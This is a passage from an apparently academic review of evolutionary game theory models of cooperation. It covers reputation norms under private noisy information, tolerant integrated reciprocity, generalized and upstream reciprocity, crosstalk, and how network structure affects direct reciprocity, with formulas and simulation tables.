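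These figures leave out the consequences of a refusal, which can be worse than the refusal itself. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates until Alice mistakenly believes she saw Bob refuse to help Cleo. If Alice trusts her experience, she keeps helping Bob, because he has always helped her. If she trusts reputation or requires both records to be good, she refuses Bob when they next meet. The others still think well of Bob, so they see her refuse a good recipient. Under scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, this gives her a bad reputation, and the others now refuse her too. If she needs only one of the two records to be good, she helps Bob and keeps her good reputation. Her opinion of him stays wrong until she next sees him help somebody, but she never acts on it.

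Trusting experience has a different weakness. If Bob means to help Alice but fails, she retaliates, and the two can end up in the kind of feud that makes tit-for-tat fragile. An agent that cooperates when either experience or reputation is good would overlook the accident, since Bob is still treating everybody else well.

### How private opinions drift apart

Alice's mistake spreads because the others don't share it. The classical results on the leading eight norms rule this out by assuming that reputations are public. Glynatsi and colleagues call that assumption "a strong idealization".

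*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) calculates how reputations change by considering what the donor and the observer each think of the recipient. A simplified version shows how much private opinions matter. Assume that everyone helps those they consider good, that opinions are independent, and that an observer reaches the wrong verdict with probability η. Under simple standing, the share g of agents whom a typical observer considers good then satisfies

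g = (1 − η)g² + ηg(1 − g) + (1 − η)(1 − g).

In the first term, the donor and observer both think well of the recipient, so the donor helps and looks good unless the observer errs. The second term is the case of Alice and Bob, where the observer thinks well of the recipient but the donor does not and refuses to help. The donor then looks good only through an error. In the last term, the observer thinks badly of the recipient, and under simple standing, the donor may either help or refuse.

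With errors in 5 per cent of verdicts, g is 0.81. It would be 0.95 if opinions were public, because donor and observer could not disagree. With errors in 1 per cent of verdicts, a typical observer considers 9 per cent of agents bad, compared with 1 per cent if opinions were public. Stern judging does even worse, because its equation for g has only one solution, g = 1/2, for any error rate above zero. Whatever a donor does, observers who disagree about the recipient reach opposite verdicts, and in the long run a reputation is no more informative than a random guess.

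Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated all of the leading eight under these conditions. Each population had 30 agents following one of the norms, 30 who always cooperated and 30 who always defected. Agents saw 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. In a second set of simulations, 50 agents could switch between the norm, always cooperating and always defecting, with a benefit five times the cost. The table gives the results for the five norms that have names:

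| Norm | Followers considered good by other followers | Defectors considered good by followers | Use of the norm when agents can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Followers of simple standing mostly think well of each other, yet they lose to defectors. Under this norm, an agent that refuses to help a bad recipient earns a good reputation, even if its own reputation was bad. Two defectors who meet can therefore both gain good reputations by refusing each other, and this happens more often as defectors become more common. The judging norm survives half the time but produces no cooperation, because its followers end up considering everyone bad.

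Consistent standing competes best. Under this norm, exactly one action earns a good reputation in each situation, and when two bad agents meet, that action is to help. But even when its followers observe every interaction, they cooperate with each other less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate exceeds 5 per cent. Hilbe and colleagues also examined what happens after a single disagreement in a population that makes no further mistakes. Under four of the eight norms, including stern judging, staying and judging, the population could split permanently into two camps that considered each other bad. Under consistent standing, the population always recovered, but slowly, which gives new errors time to accumulate.

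Forgiveness improves tit-for-tat but does little for these norms. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two kinds. When observers sometimes gave a good reputation to someone who should get a bad one, cooperation became rarer under every norm, because each observer forgave independently and so created new disagreements. When donors sometimes helped recipients they considered bad, cooperation rose only under the staying norm, and only slightly. Both kinds of forgiveness increased cooperation among agents who all followed the same norm, but they also led agents to give defectors more help once defectors were present.

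Keeping a finer record works better. In simulations, agents scored each other from −5 to +5 and considered anyone at zero or above good, so they did not change their minds after one bad observation. Three of the leading eight, including consistent standing and staying, then kept cooperation at around 85 per cent even with an error rate of 10 per cent. Simple standing and stern judging were not among the three.

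An agent could also give priority to its own experience. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, simulated agents who put either private or public information first. When agents put public information first and considered the opinions of both friends and enemies, cooperation was high for a time, but then defectors invaded and the population fragmented. Putting private information first reduced polarization and invasions but also limited cooperation. Populations were both stable and prosperous only when agents ignored their enemies' opinions and relied on past experience or friends' recommendations.

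### Refusing only when both records are bad

Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) studied agents who consider both their own experience with a partner and the partner's reputation. Under the most successful strategy, tolerant integrated reciprocity, an agent refuses to cooperate only if the partner has defected against it and also has a bad reputation (*Reputation or personal experience?*, an informal account of the work).

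In agent-based simulations covering a wide range of social norms, agents sometimes failed to act as intended and sometimes misjudged reputations. Tolerant integrated reciprocity maintained cooperation under more norms than strategies based on reputation alone did, and the difference grew as errors became more common. It was most robust under the standing norm, where cooperation stayed high despite substantial errors of both kinds.

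The equation for private opinions can be extended to show why the rule tolerates errors so well. Suppose that an intended act of help fails with probability s. Agents who accept either record refuse on purpose only if the partner refused them last time and also has a bad reputation. The total rate of refusals, R, is then

R = s + (1 − s)(1 − g)R.

If both kinds of error occur 5 per cent of the time, and everyone uses the same rule and the same norm, agents in a large population help each other at these rates:

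| Norm | Trust reputation | Accept either |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 32.8% | 94.5% |
| Simple standing | 72.2% | 94.5% |
| Stern judging | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Shunning | 5.0% | 74.0% |

Cooperation can reach at most 95 per cent, because one in twenty intended acts of help fails. Agents that help when either their own experience or the partner's reputation is good come close to this limit under scoring and simple standing. They also do well under stern judging, even though reputations there carry no information. If agents rely on experience alone, or require both records to be good, cooperation breaks down completely in the long run, because they answer every accidental refusal with another and nothing stops the retaliation.

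The calculation leaves out defectors, so it does not explain why standing did better than scoring in the simulations. A tolerant agent sometimes helps a partner with a bad reputation because the partner has treated it well, and sometimes refuses one because the partner has treated it badly too. Simple standing is the only norm of the four in the table under which neither action harms the agent's reputation. Helping is penalised under stern judging and shunning, and refusing is penalised under scoring and shunning. The penalty for refusing matters more when there are many defectors. This is probably the main reason that tolerance works well with standing.

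Schmid and colleagues found a similar benefit from tolerance when they gave agents a third, neutral opinion between good and bad. They compared three strategies for treating neutral partners, with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 5 per cent. Agents who always helped neutral partners sustained cooperation and did better than both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. When agents helped neutral partners only half the time, unconditional cooperators could invade. When they always refused, cooperation among the agents broke down.

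However, tolerance cannot fix simple standing's weakness against defectors. An agent that accepts either record will help any defector who has a good reputation, even after that defector has cheated it. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, this would have applied to 31 per cent of the defectors. The rule therefore protects existing cooperation better than it establishes cooperation among defectors.

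### When different agents trust different records

Some agents in a population may also rely on experience while others rely on reputation. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, Phelps (2016) let tit-for-tat players compete with image scorers, who help anyone whose public score is not negative. The groups had 3, 6 or 10 members, few enough for the same agents to meet repeatedly. Observers made no errors, but an agent's reputation could still differ from a partner's experience of it, because an image scorer that refuses to help a defector lowers its own score.

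Phelps estimated the payoff of each strategy in every possible group from 100,000 simulations, with a benefit ten times the cost. He then calculated how selection would change the strategies' shares in a larger population from which the groups were drawn. In groups of three with 100 interactions, the average payoffs were:

| Group | Tit-for-tat player | Image scorer | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
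| One of each | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Two tit-for-tat players, one defector | 0.45 | – | 0.06 |
| Two image scorers, one defector | – | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Any mix without defectors | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |

In the group with one of each, the scorer does slightly better because it can learn about the defector by watching, while the tit-for-tat player has to be cheated first. But two scorers do badly together, because each loses its good score by refusing the defector, and then they refuse each other. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, because each responds only to how the other treats it. Personal experience therefore identifies a cooperative partner correctly where reputation fails, even though nobody has made a mistake.

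Neither scorers nor tit-for-tat players displaced the other. When groups of six could also include unconditional cooperators, scorers were on average the most common of the three cooperative strategies, followed by tit-for-tat players. When the same agents rarely met again, tit-for-tat was no more common than unconditional cooperation, because tit-for-tat players help every new partner. With more interactions, their share approached that of the scorers. Both strategies also survived when Phelps lowered the benefit to 3.5 times the cost, but there was less cooperation overall.

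Phelps concludes that trust based on experience is worth using alongside reputation wherever agents are likely to meet again. The coexistence of the two strategies is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because once the defectors have gone, both earn 0.9 in any mixture and selection favors neither. The difference between 0.45 and 0.15 is stronger evidence, since it shows how much scorers lose by misreading each other's justified refusals.

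### Why the theorem still holds

Schmid and colleagues proved that a receptivity between 0 and 1 never makes full cooperation possible where both extremes fail. This seems to contradict the success of tolerant integrated reciprocity, but the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Schmid and colleagues | Tolerant integrated reciprocity | Phelps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each partner | one opinion, which new information replaces | two, consulted together | either past treatment or a public score |
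| Norm | scoring, with random forgiveness | many | scoring |
| Errors | in observing third parties | in acting and in judging reputations | none |
| Question | can full cooperation be an equilibrium? | does cooperation survive errors? | which strategies survive selection? |

An agent with an intermediate λ sometimes acts on experience and sometimes on reputation, so its error rate is a weighted average of the two sources' error rates. If experience is wrong about 2 per cent of cooperators and reputation is wrong about 10 per cent, an agent that relies on each half the time will wrongly refuse 6 per cent of them. An agent that cooperates when either record is good will refuse only those for whom both records are wrong. If the errors are independent, the two rates multiply, and it will refuse 0.2 per cent.

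The more general proof by Schmid and colleagues allows strategies of any complexity, but it holds only as errors become rare, while tolerant integrated reciprocity has its advantage when errors are common.

Surviving errors is also a weaker property than being an equilibrium. Helping a partner whenever either experience or reputation is good is not an equilibrium when relationships are long and information is accurate. Suppose everyone follows this rule except Bob, who always refuses the same sixth of his partners and always helps the rest. Those he helps always help him because their own experience of him is good. Those he refuses still help him whenever the last thing they saw him do to somebody else was good, which is five times out of six. Bob receives help in 35 out of 36 meetings but gives it in only 30. With b = 3 and c = 1, he earns about 2.08 per round, compared with 2 for everyone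 else. The strategies that Yamamoto and colleagues simulated respond to a partner's two records, and none of them permanently singles out particular partners to refuse.

Alice faces a dilemma because Bob's bad reputation may be a mistake, in which case refusing him would do harm, or he may be exploiting others while treating her well. His victims can deter this exploitation by responding to their own experience. If partners are almost certain to meet again, they need to refuse him only a third of the time after he has refused them, however good his reputation is. This is as forgiving as generous tit-for-tat. If pairs don't meet often enough for this to work, the partners Bob treats well must deter him by sometimes refusing him because of what he does to others.

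## Does helping because one has been helped add anything?

Generalized reciprocity takes less memory than any other way of responding to others' behaviour. An agent helps the next agent it meets if the last one helped it, and refuses if the last one refused. It doesn't need to recognise anyone or know anyone's reputation, so even animals with modest memories might manage it. Norway rats that had received help from unknown partners became over 20 per cent more likely to help other unknown rats (Rutte and Taborsky, 2007).

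In a group of two, generalized reciprocity is the same as tit-for-tat, because help can only go back to the agent who gave it. In a larger group, it usually goes to someone else. Suppose Alice helps Bob in a population of 50, Bob helps the next agent he meets, and so on. Alice gains only if the chain gets back to her. If one agent in ten ignores how its last partner treated it, the chance that the chain reaches her is about 16 per cent, however long the game lasts. With b = 3 and c = 1, she needs a chance of at least one third to recover her cost on average, so no more than about 4 agents in 100 can ignore how they were treated.

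Generalized reciprocators also don't choose whom to help, so a defector receives help as often as anyone else without giving any. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the evolution of generalized reciprocity*, proved that in a large well-mixed population the strategy cannot be stable against both unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators, whatever the payoffs of the game.

### All three kinds of experience in one model

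*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* adds a probability γ to the model of Schmid and colleagues. After dealing with one partner, an agent updates its opinion of every other agent with probability γ, as if that agent had behaved as the partner did. If Cleo refuses Alice, Alice may think badly of Bob. Agents use generalized reciprocity when λ = 0 and γ = 1, and direct reciprocity when λ = γ = 0.

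Generalized reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if δ is greater than c/b, which is also the condition for direct reciprocity. The conditions match because, if nobody breaks the chain, the chance that Alice's help returns to her before play stops is δ, the same as her chance of meeting Bob again.

But agents can forgive far fewer defections. Under direct reciprocity, the limit is that of generous tit-for-tat, 1 − c/(δb). Under generalized reciprocity, it is

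q_G = 1 − (c + cδ(n − 2)) / (bδ + cδ(n − 2)).

For n = 50, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the first formula gives 1 − 1/2.7, or 0.63. The second gives 1 − 44.2/45.9, or 0.04. An agent that forgives a defection breaks the link between how others treat it and what it does next, and a chain through a large population has many such links. The limit for generalized reciprocity therefore falls as the population grows:

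| Population size | Direct reciprocity | Generalized reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.004 |

Learning agents are therefore unlikely to come across a generalized strategy that works. If a population of 50 adopts random values of p and q, the chance that an agent's best reply is to always cooperate is about 20 per cent under direct reciprocity, but less than 0.1 per cent under generalized reciprocity.

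Mixing the two can be worse than using either alone. Consider one permanent defector among 49 agents who never forgive, with δ = 0.63. The model's formulas give these results:

| | Direct only (γ = 0) | Mixed (γ = 0.1) | Generalized only (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators help each other | 100% | 85% | 37% |
| Reciprocators help the defector | 37% | 73% | 37% |
| Defector's payoff | 1.11 | 2.20 | 1.11 |
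| Reciprocators' average payoff | 1.95 | 1.66 | 0.72 |

The defector would earn 2 by cooperating like everybody else, so it gains by defecting only in the mixed population. Deterring defection there would require a δ of at least 0.74, compared with 0.33 for either kind of reciprocity alone. Even γ = 0.1 has a large effect, as does a receptivity of 0.1, because an agent's own experience of the defector lasts until their next meeting only 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise the agent judges the defector by how somebody else treated the agent, and most of the others are helpful.

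### Why agents fail to learn it

The last column of the table shows why an equilibrium based on generalized reciprocity is hard to reach. The defector earns less than it would by cooperating, which is all that an equilibrium requires. But it earns more than the reciprocators, because its refusals have spread through the population and reduced their earnings more than its own, so agents who copy whoever earns most will copy the defector.

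The simulations in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* confirm this. Populations of 50 that could use only generalized reciprocity ended up defecting, however long their games lasted, even when the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. When new strategies were rare, making generalized reciprocity available alongside direct and indirect reciprocity reduced cooperation under most conditions. In one case with very long games and few errors (δ = 0.999, ε = 0.001), cooperation was common through direct reciprocity when generalized reciprocity was unavailable. When it was available, populations used the three kinds about equally often, and those that used generalized reciprocity rarely cooperated.

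Cooperation collapsed in stages. When everyone helps, agents that use generalized reciprocity, passing on the help they receive, behave just like agents that use direct reciprocity, relying on their own experience. Generalized reciprocity can therefore spread by chance. Once it has replaced direct reciprocity, defectors invade easily. Cooperation then rarely recovers, because defectors who use generalized reciprocity are hard to displace.

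More frequent exploration prevented this collapse. When agents adopted a random strategy in about one update in ten, cooperation through direct reciprocity dominated. At much lower or higher rates, cooperation fell to about half and no kind of reciprocity prevailed. This is probably because exploration keeps some defectors in the population, so agents who pass on bad treatment no longer behave like agents who remember who was responsible. These runs used δ = 0.999 and no observation errors, conditions that particularly favor direct reciprocity.

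The model also leaves out any fitness loss from memory. Rankin and Taborsky argue that if recognising and remembering partners reduces fitness, this could stop direct reciprocity from evolving and leave room for the simpler strategy. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* suggests instead that such a loss would make defection even more likely. Neither model includes it, so the disagreement is unresolved.

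### When one relationship affects another

An agent may also mean to treat each partner on its merits but let its experience with one affect how it treats another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, call this crosstalk. In their model, each agent keeps a separate memory of every partner. With a fixed probability, the crosstalk rate, it acts on its memory of the last partner it met instead of its memory of the current one. The mathematics is the same whether the agent does this deliberately, to pass on help it has received, or out of confusion.

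Crosstalk can destroy cooperation among tit-for-tat players. In one simulation, Reiter and colleagues placed a permanent defector in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid of tit-for-tat players. The players next to the defector passed its defections on to their other neighbours, and eventually all 24 were defecting. The same happens on every network they examined, at any crosstalk rate above zero. When the players instead forgave a third of all defections, only those near the defector suffered.

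Some forgiveness is therefore essential, but crosstalk also lowers the amount that a population can afford. For 16 agents who all deal with each other, with b = 3 and c = 1, the equations of the model give these upper limits on forgiveness:

| Crosstalk rate | Highest share of defections that agents can forgive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |

Above the limit, a lone defector earns more on average than the others. Forgiveness stops refusals from spreading, but it also gives the defector more help. At low crosstalk rates, stopping the spread matters more, and the level of forgiveness that gives cooperators their greatest advantage rises with the rate. When the rate is too high for agents to contain the spread, they do better to forgive less, which keeps the defector's payoff down.

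Crosstalk harms cooperation more in dense networks. In a group of 16, agents that forgive a third of defections earn more than the defector at crosstalk rates up to 0.41 when everyone interacts with everyone else, and up to 0.85 when they form a circle. An agent in a circle has only two partners, so half the time its last partner is also its current one and crosstalk makes no difference. When strategies could evolve at a crosstalk rate of 0.5, with a benefit ten times the cost, cooperation emerged on the circle and the grid but not in the fully connected group. Agents could imitate anyone in the population, which ruled out the usual advantage of cooperative clusters.

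Crosstalk can also spread cooperation. Reiter and colleagues found that one unconditional cooperator could raise the cooperation rate among tit-for-tat players who occasionally made mistakes. Among forgiving agents with no defector present, crosstalk sped up the return to full cooperation after a single defection.

### Bringing the help back

Generalized reciprocity can support cooperation only if those who pass help on receive it more often than defectors do. Limiting who meets whom is one way to achieve this. In *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude*, Nowak and Roch (2007) arranged agents along a line. As Rankin and Taborsky describe the model, an agent who receives help passes it to its left or right neighbour with equal probability, so half the time it goes back to the helper. If one agent in ten breaks the chain, help on a long line returns to the first helper about 63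 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the well-mixed population of 50. For b = 3 and c = 1, helping can bring a net benefit even if four agents in ten break the chain.

Nowak and Roch also found that generalized reciprocity can persist alongside direct reciprocity. But agents in their model pass on help and not refusals, while *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* reports that people do pass on bad treatment. The two mechanisms also don't compete in Nowak and Roch's model, because direct reciprocity acts as a reward that an agent gives after receiving help. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, agents must instead choose which experience to act on, and adding generalized reciprocity to direct reciprocity makes defection more common.

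Short loops in a large network support upstream reciprocity less well than a line does. Real social networks contain many triangles, through which help could return to the giver in three steps. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, examined when universal cooperation is an equilibrium on such networks. Triangles and other short loops made little difference, and cooperation became less likely as the population grew, even when triangles were abundant.

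Rankin and Taborsky model assortment directly by having an agent meet somebody with its own strategy with probability v, and otherwise a random member of the population. In the donation game, generalized reciprocators can resist defectors if v is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example. However, unconditional cooperators can resist defectors under the same condition, and also displace the generalized reciprocators. Assortment alone is enough to sustain cooperation here, so passing help on adds nothing.

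This changes if cooperation has diminishing returns. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, but two agents who help each other earn 1 each instead of 2. If half of the generalized reciprocators start by helping, their strategy is stable for v between 0.5 and 0.75. Unconditional cooperators can keep out defectors only if v exceeds about 0.67, so between 0.5 and 0.67 only generalized reciprocators can. However, they continue to help each other only half the time, because each act of help among them leads to exactly one more.

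### Passing help on and rewarding those who do

Reputation can also direct help towards those who pass it on. In Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity*, each agent of a new type combines the two kinds of behaviour. If it has just received help, it helps its next partner whatever that partner's reputation. If not, it helps only partners with a good reputation. These integrated reciprocators can coexist with defectors in a large well-mixed population, where their share is

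(b − 2c)/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, they make up half of the population. If b is ten times c, their share is 89 per cent. Reciprocators pass on help without checking reputations, and defectors exploit this help, but reciprocators receive rewards that defectors do not.

How agents earn a reputation determines whether this mixture lasts. Ordinary scoring again penalises justified refusals to help, so unconditional cooperators can slowly take over and let defectors return. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried a rule that judges agents only after they have received help. Those who pass it on get a good reputation, those who refuse get a bad one, and everyone else's stays the same. An agent that has not just received help can therefore refuse a defector without penalty.

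Under this rule, if agents make no errors in carrying out actions, even a few integrated reciprocators can invade a population of defectors when b is greater than 2c. Adding generalized reciprocity therefore helps, because reputation alone normally requires a critical mass of cooperators. However, defectors never disappear, and with b = 3 and c = 1, agents help in only 37.5 per cent of encounters. Errors make a critical mass necessary again, and agents who pass help on but never reward anyone can also invade.

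The gain depends on combining both behaviours in one agent. Sasaki and colleagues modelled upstream reciprocators, who only pass help on, and downstream reciprocators, who only consider reputation, as separate types. Cooperation was then no more stable than with reputation alone, and random fluctuations eventually led to universal defection.

*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) also kept the two types separate but placed them on networks with defectors. Every agent had the same number of neighbours and dealt with each about once per generation, so direct reciprocity had little chance to operate. The benefit was ten times the cost, and everyone knew everyone else's score. Without downstream reciprocators, there was almost no cooperation except in small groups or when agents had very few neighbours. Adding them raised cooperation under all three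 of the study's rules for replacing agents.

Whether upstream reciprocators benefited depended on how long an agent's past counted. Under two of the rules, every agent began each generation with a good reputation and a readiness to help. Upstream reciprocators then earned good reputations by helping, downstream reciprocators rewarded them, and they passed the help on. Under the third rule, only newcomers started afresh. An upstream reciprocator that met a defector refused its next partner and got a bad reputation. Downstream reciprocators could not tell it from a defector and refused it too, so it did not receive the help it needed to start helping again.

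With all three types present, upstream reciprocators were most common when agents had about three to five neighbours. That many neighbours let the two kinds of reciprocators form clusters together while limiting their contact with defectors. Under the third rule, upstream reciprocators survived in large numbers even without downstream reciprocators, but most of them had stopped helping.

Dubey and Chakraborty compare populations with and without downstream reciprocators, but not with and without upstream ones. So their results show that reputation can keep generalized reciprocity from failing, but not that generalized reciprocity helps reputation-based cooperation. In Sasaki and colleagues' model it does help, because those who pass help on earn a reward and those who fail to do so lose it. But when agents rely on their general experience instead of what they know about a partner, defectors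 escape the consequences of their behaviour and cooperators suffer for it.

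## Do fixed neighbours make repeated dealings more effective?

Fixed neighbours strengthen direct reciprocity partly because an agent with few partners meets each of them more often. Suppose an agent has time for 98 interactions. In a well-mixed population of 50, it will meet each of the other 49 agents about twice, which corresponds to a continuation probability δ of 0.5. If it deals with only four neighbours, it will meet each 24 or 25 times, and δ rises to 0.96.

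Most models that combine the two mechanisms exclude this effect by keeping the number of rounds per pair the same. Population structure often still makes a difference, because direct reciprocity has a weakness that more rounds cannot fix.

### How reciprocity undermines itself

In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, everyone always cooperates. A mutant that cooperates unconditionally behaves the same way and earns the same, so selection neither favours nor removes it. Its share of the population drifts up and down by chance. If the share drifts high enough, defectors find plenty of partners who never retaliate. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, defectors can invade once the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds

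1 − c/(δb),

which is 63 per cent. Longer relationships barely help, since the figure is still only 67 per cent if partners always meet again.

This is an indirect invasion. Defectors could not have invaded the original population, but a neutral mutant, which earns exactly what the residents earn, made their invasion possible. Replacing tit-for-tat with a cleverer strategy does not solve the problem. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, showed that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because every strategy has neutral mutants.

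Defection can be invaded in the same way. Among permanent defectors, an agent that defects at first but would return any cooperation earns nothing, just as they do, so it too can spread by chance. Once such agents are common, a newcomer that cooperates twice in a row loses c in the first round and then benefits from mutual cooperation. It earns more than the others if δ is greater than c/b. A population can therefore move in and out of cooperation indefinitely. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), indirect invasions account for more than 80 per cent of the transitions in simulated populations of over 500 agents, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

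### What a little assortment changes

How much time a population spends cooperating depends on which mutants can appear, so a model with a short list of strategies may leave out those that undermine cooperation. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by allowing every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. Each of the automaton's internal states prescribes an action, and the partner's response determines the next state. Unconditional cooperation needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two. Every automaton has a finite number of states, but that number has no upper limit, so the strategy space is infinite.

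In simulations by van Veelen and colleagues, populations without structure kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was much more common. When the researchers added a small amount of assortment, so that agents with the same strategy met somewhat more often than by chance, cooperation rose to a high level and agents sustained it with conditional strategies.

A calculation with only three strategies shows why a little assortment can do so much. As before, v is the probability that an agent meets somebody with its own strategy instead of a random member of the population. Rare defectors then waste some of their meetings on each other. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, they can invade a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators only if the latter are at least this common:

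| Assortment v | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 1/3 or more | defectors cannot invade |

Assortment has an even larger effect on the way out of defection. A rare tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector it meets, but earns 20 over the course of a relationship with another tit-for-tat player. It can therefore invade a population of defectors if

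v > c(1 − δ)/(b − cδ),

which is less than 5 per cent in this example. Unconditional cooperators would need v to exceed 1/3. Repetition makes the few meetings between reciprocators so valuable that they need hardly any help in finding each other.

Julián García summed up the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a press release about the study. But when structure already makes cooperation very likely, too much repetition can reduce it, because reciprocity can protect defection as well as cooperation. Unconditional cooperators take over in a one-shot game with strong assortment, whereas in a repeated game, a population that defects in certain rounds can sustain that defection by punishing anyone who cooperates in them.

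Assortment also doesn't require fixed neighbours. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025), agents can leave a partner and look for another. If cooperators stay with each other but leave defectors, most of those looking for a partner are defectors, so defectors mostly meet each other. This works best when defectors are fairly common. When they are rare, they earn less against a resident strategy that doesn't create this assortment.

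### Reciprocators on a network

On a network, agents meet only their neighbours and also compete with agents nearby. Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out what this does to tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors when everyone has k neighbours, the population is large and selection is weak. They found that a network acts like a well-mixed population with altered payoffs. Whenever a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, a correction H is added to its payoff and subtracted from the defector's. If A = (b − c)/(1 − δ) is what two tit-for-tat players each earn from their relationship, the correction is

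H = (A − b − c)/(k − 2)

under birth-death updating, where offspring replace a random neighbour. Under death-birth updating, where neighbours compete for an empty place, it is

H = ((k + 1)A − b − c)/((k + 1)(k − 2)).

These formulas hold for k of at least 3. With four neighbours, as on a square grid, and b = 3 and c = 1, they imply the following minimum values of δ:

| | Well mixed | Birth-death | Death-birth |
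|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat players resist rare defectors | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| A single tit-for-tat player has a better-than-random chance of taking over | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Tit-for-tat players do better at every mixture | impossible | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Cooperation evolves more easily under death-birth updating. Unconditional cooperators would still fail on this grid, because b/c is below the number of neighbours, but tit-for-tat players succeed even if most pairs meet only once or twice. The difference comes from the factor k + 1 in the formula, which gives the payoff from mutual cooperation five times the weight of the payoffs between unlike agents.

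Under birth-death updating, the network gives an advantage to whichever strategy would earn more in an evenly split population. For b = 3 and c = 1, that is tit-for-tat if δ is above 0.5 and defection if δ is below it. The network therefore makes it harder for tit-for-tat to resist defectors but easier for it to take over. Under either rule, tit-for-tat can do better than defection in every mix of the two strategies, which never happens in a well-mixed population.

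The size of the effect depends on how long relationships last. The next table gives the benefit-to-cost ratios that Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated for a single tit-for-tat player to have a better-than-random chance of taking over:

| δ | Well mixed | Birth-death, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 21.25 | 2.67 | 7.21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.25 | 1.72 | 2.79 |
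| 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

At δ = 0.1, reciprocity contributes little, and cooperation depends almost entirely on death-birth updating on a sparse network. At δ = 0.9, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs in a well-mixed population is already low, so the network can hardly reduce it. Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that, under death-birth updating, either a small number of neighbours or a high δ is enough for cooperation.

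That conclusion probably understates how much the network contributes. The model has no unconditional cooperators, so indirect invasions cannot happen. It also assumes that agents keep track of any number of partners equally well. When Ohtsuki and Nowak let tit-for-tat players make more mistakes the more neighbours they had, sparse networks became essential even in infinitely long games. In one case, the error rate was about 12 per cent with 3 neighbours, 25 per cent with 10 and 45 per cent with 100. Under death-birth updating, the required benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.29, 2.79 and 23.5 respectively.

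Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, extended the analysis to any network and to larger sets of strategies. They describe a network by τ, the benefit-to-cost ratio it requires in a one-shot game. If partners play forever without errors, and agents can use any deterministic rule that responds to the partner's last move, more than half of all actions are cooperative once b/c exceeds

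(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5).

On a network with τ = 4, the required ratio falls from 4 in a one-shot game to 2.33 in a repeated one. When τ is very large, network structure helps little, and the required ratio in a repeated game approaches 5, which is higher than both. For ratios between 2.33 and 4, cooperation on the τ = 4 network therefore needs both repetition and network structure. If agents also take their own last move into account, the required ratio falls to 1.59 at τ = 4 and about 2.2 when τ is very large.

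Errors weaken this result considerably. For rules that respond only to the partner's last move, any error rate above zero removes the benefit of repetition and returns the threshold to τ. Deterministic rules that consider both players' last moves still help at low error rates but do harm at higher ones. When agents can respond probabilistically, which allows for forgiveness, the benefit declines gradually. Longer memory increased cooperation in long games, but when partners were unlikely to meet again, there was too little history for it to be useful.

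### Cases that need both

In *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011) included the unconditional cooperators that Ohtsuki and Nowak left out. They divided a population into sets, which could be islands, institutions or social groups. Agents play the repeated game with everyone in their own set, but compete with the whole population to reproduce. Offspring inherit the parent's strategy and usually stay in its set, but on average ν offspring per generation, across the whole population, move to a random set. Each agent either always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat. Selection opposes defection if defectors make up less than a third of the population in the long run.

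Under weak selection and with rare mutation, defection's success depends on how it does in separate contests with the other two strategies. In each contest, one adds up what defectors earn against their own kind and against the other strategy, and subtracts what the other strategy earns in the same way. Without structure, defection leads unconditional cooperation by

b + c − (b − c) = 2c.

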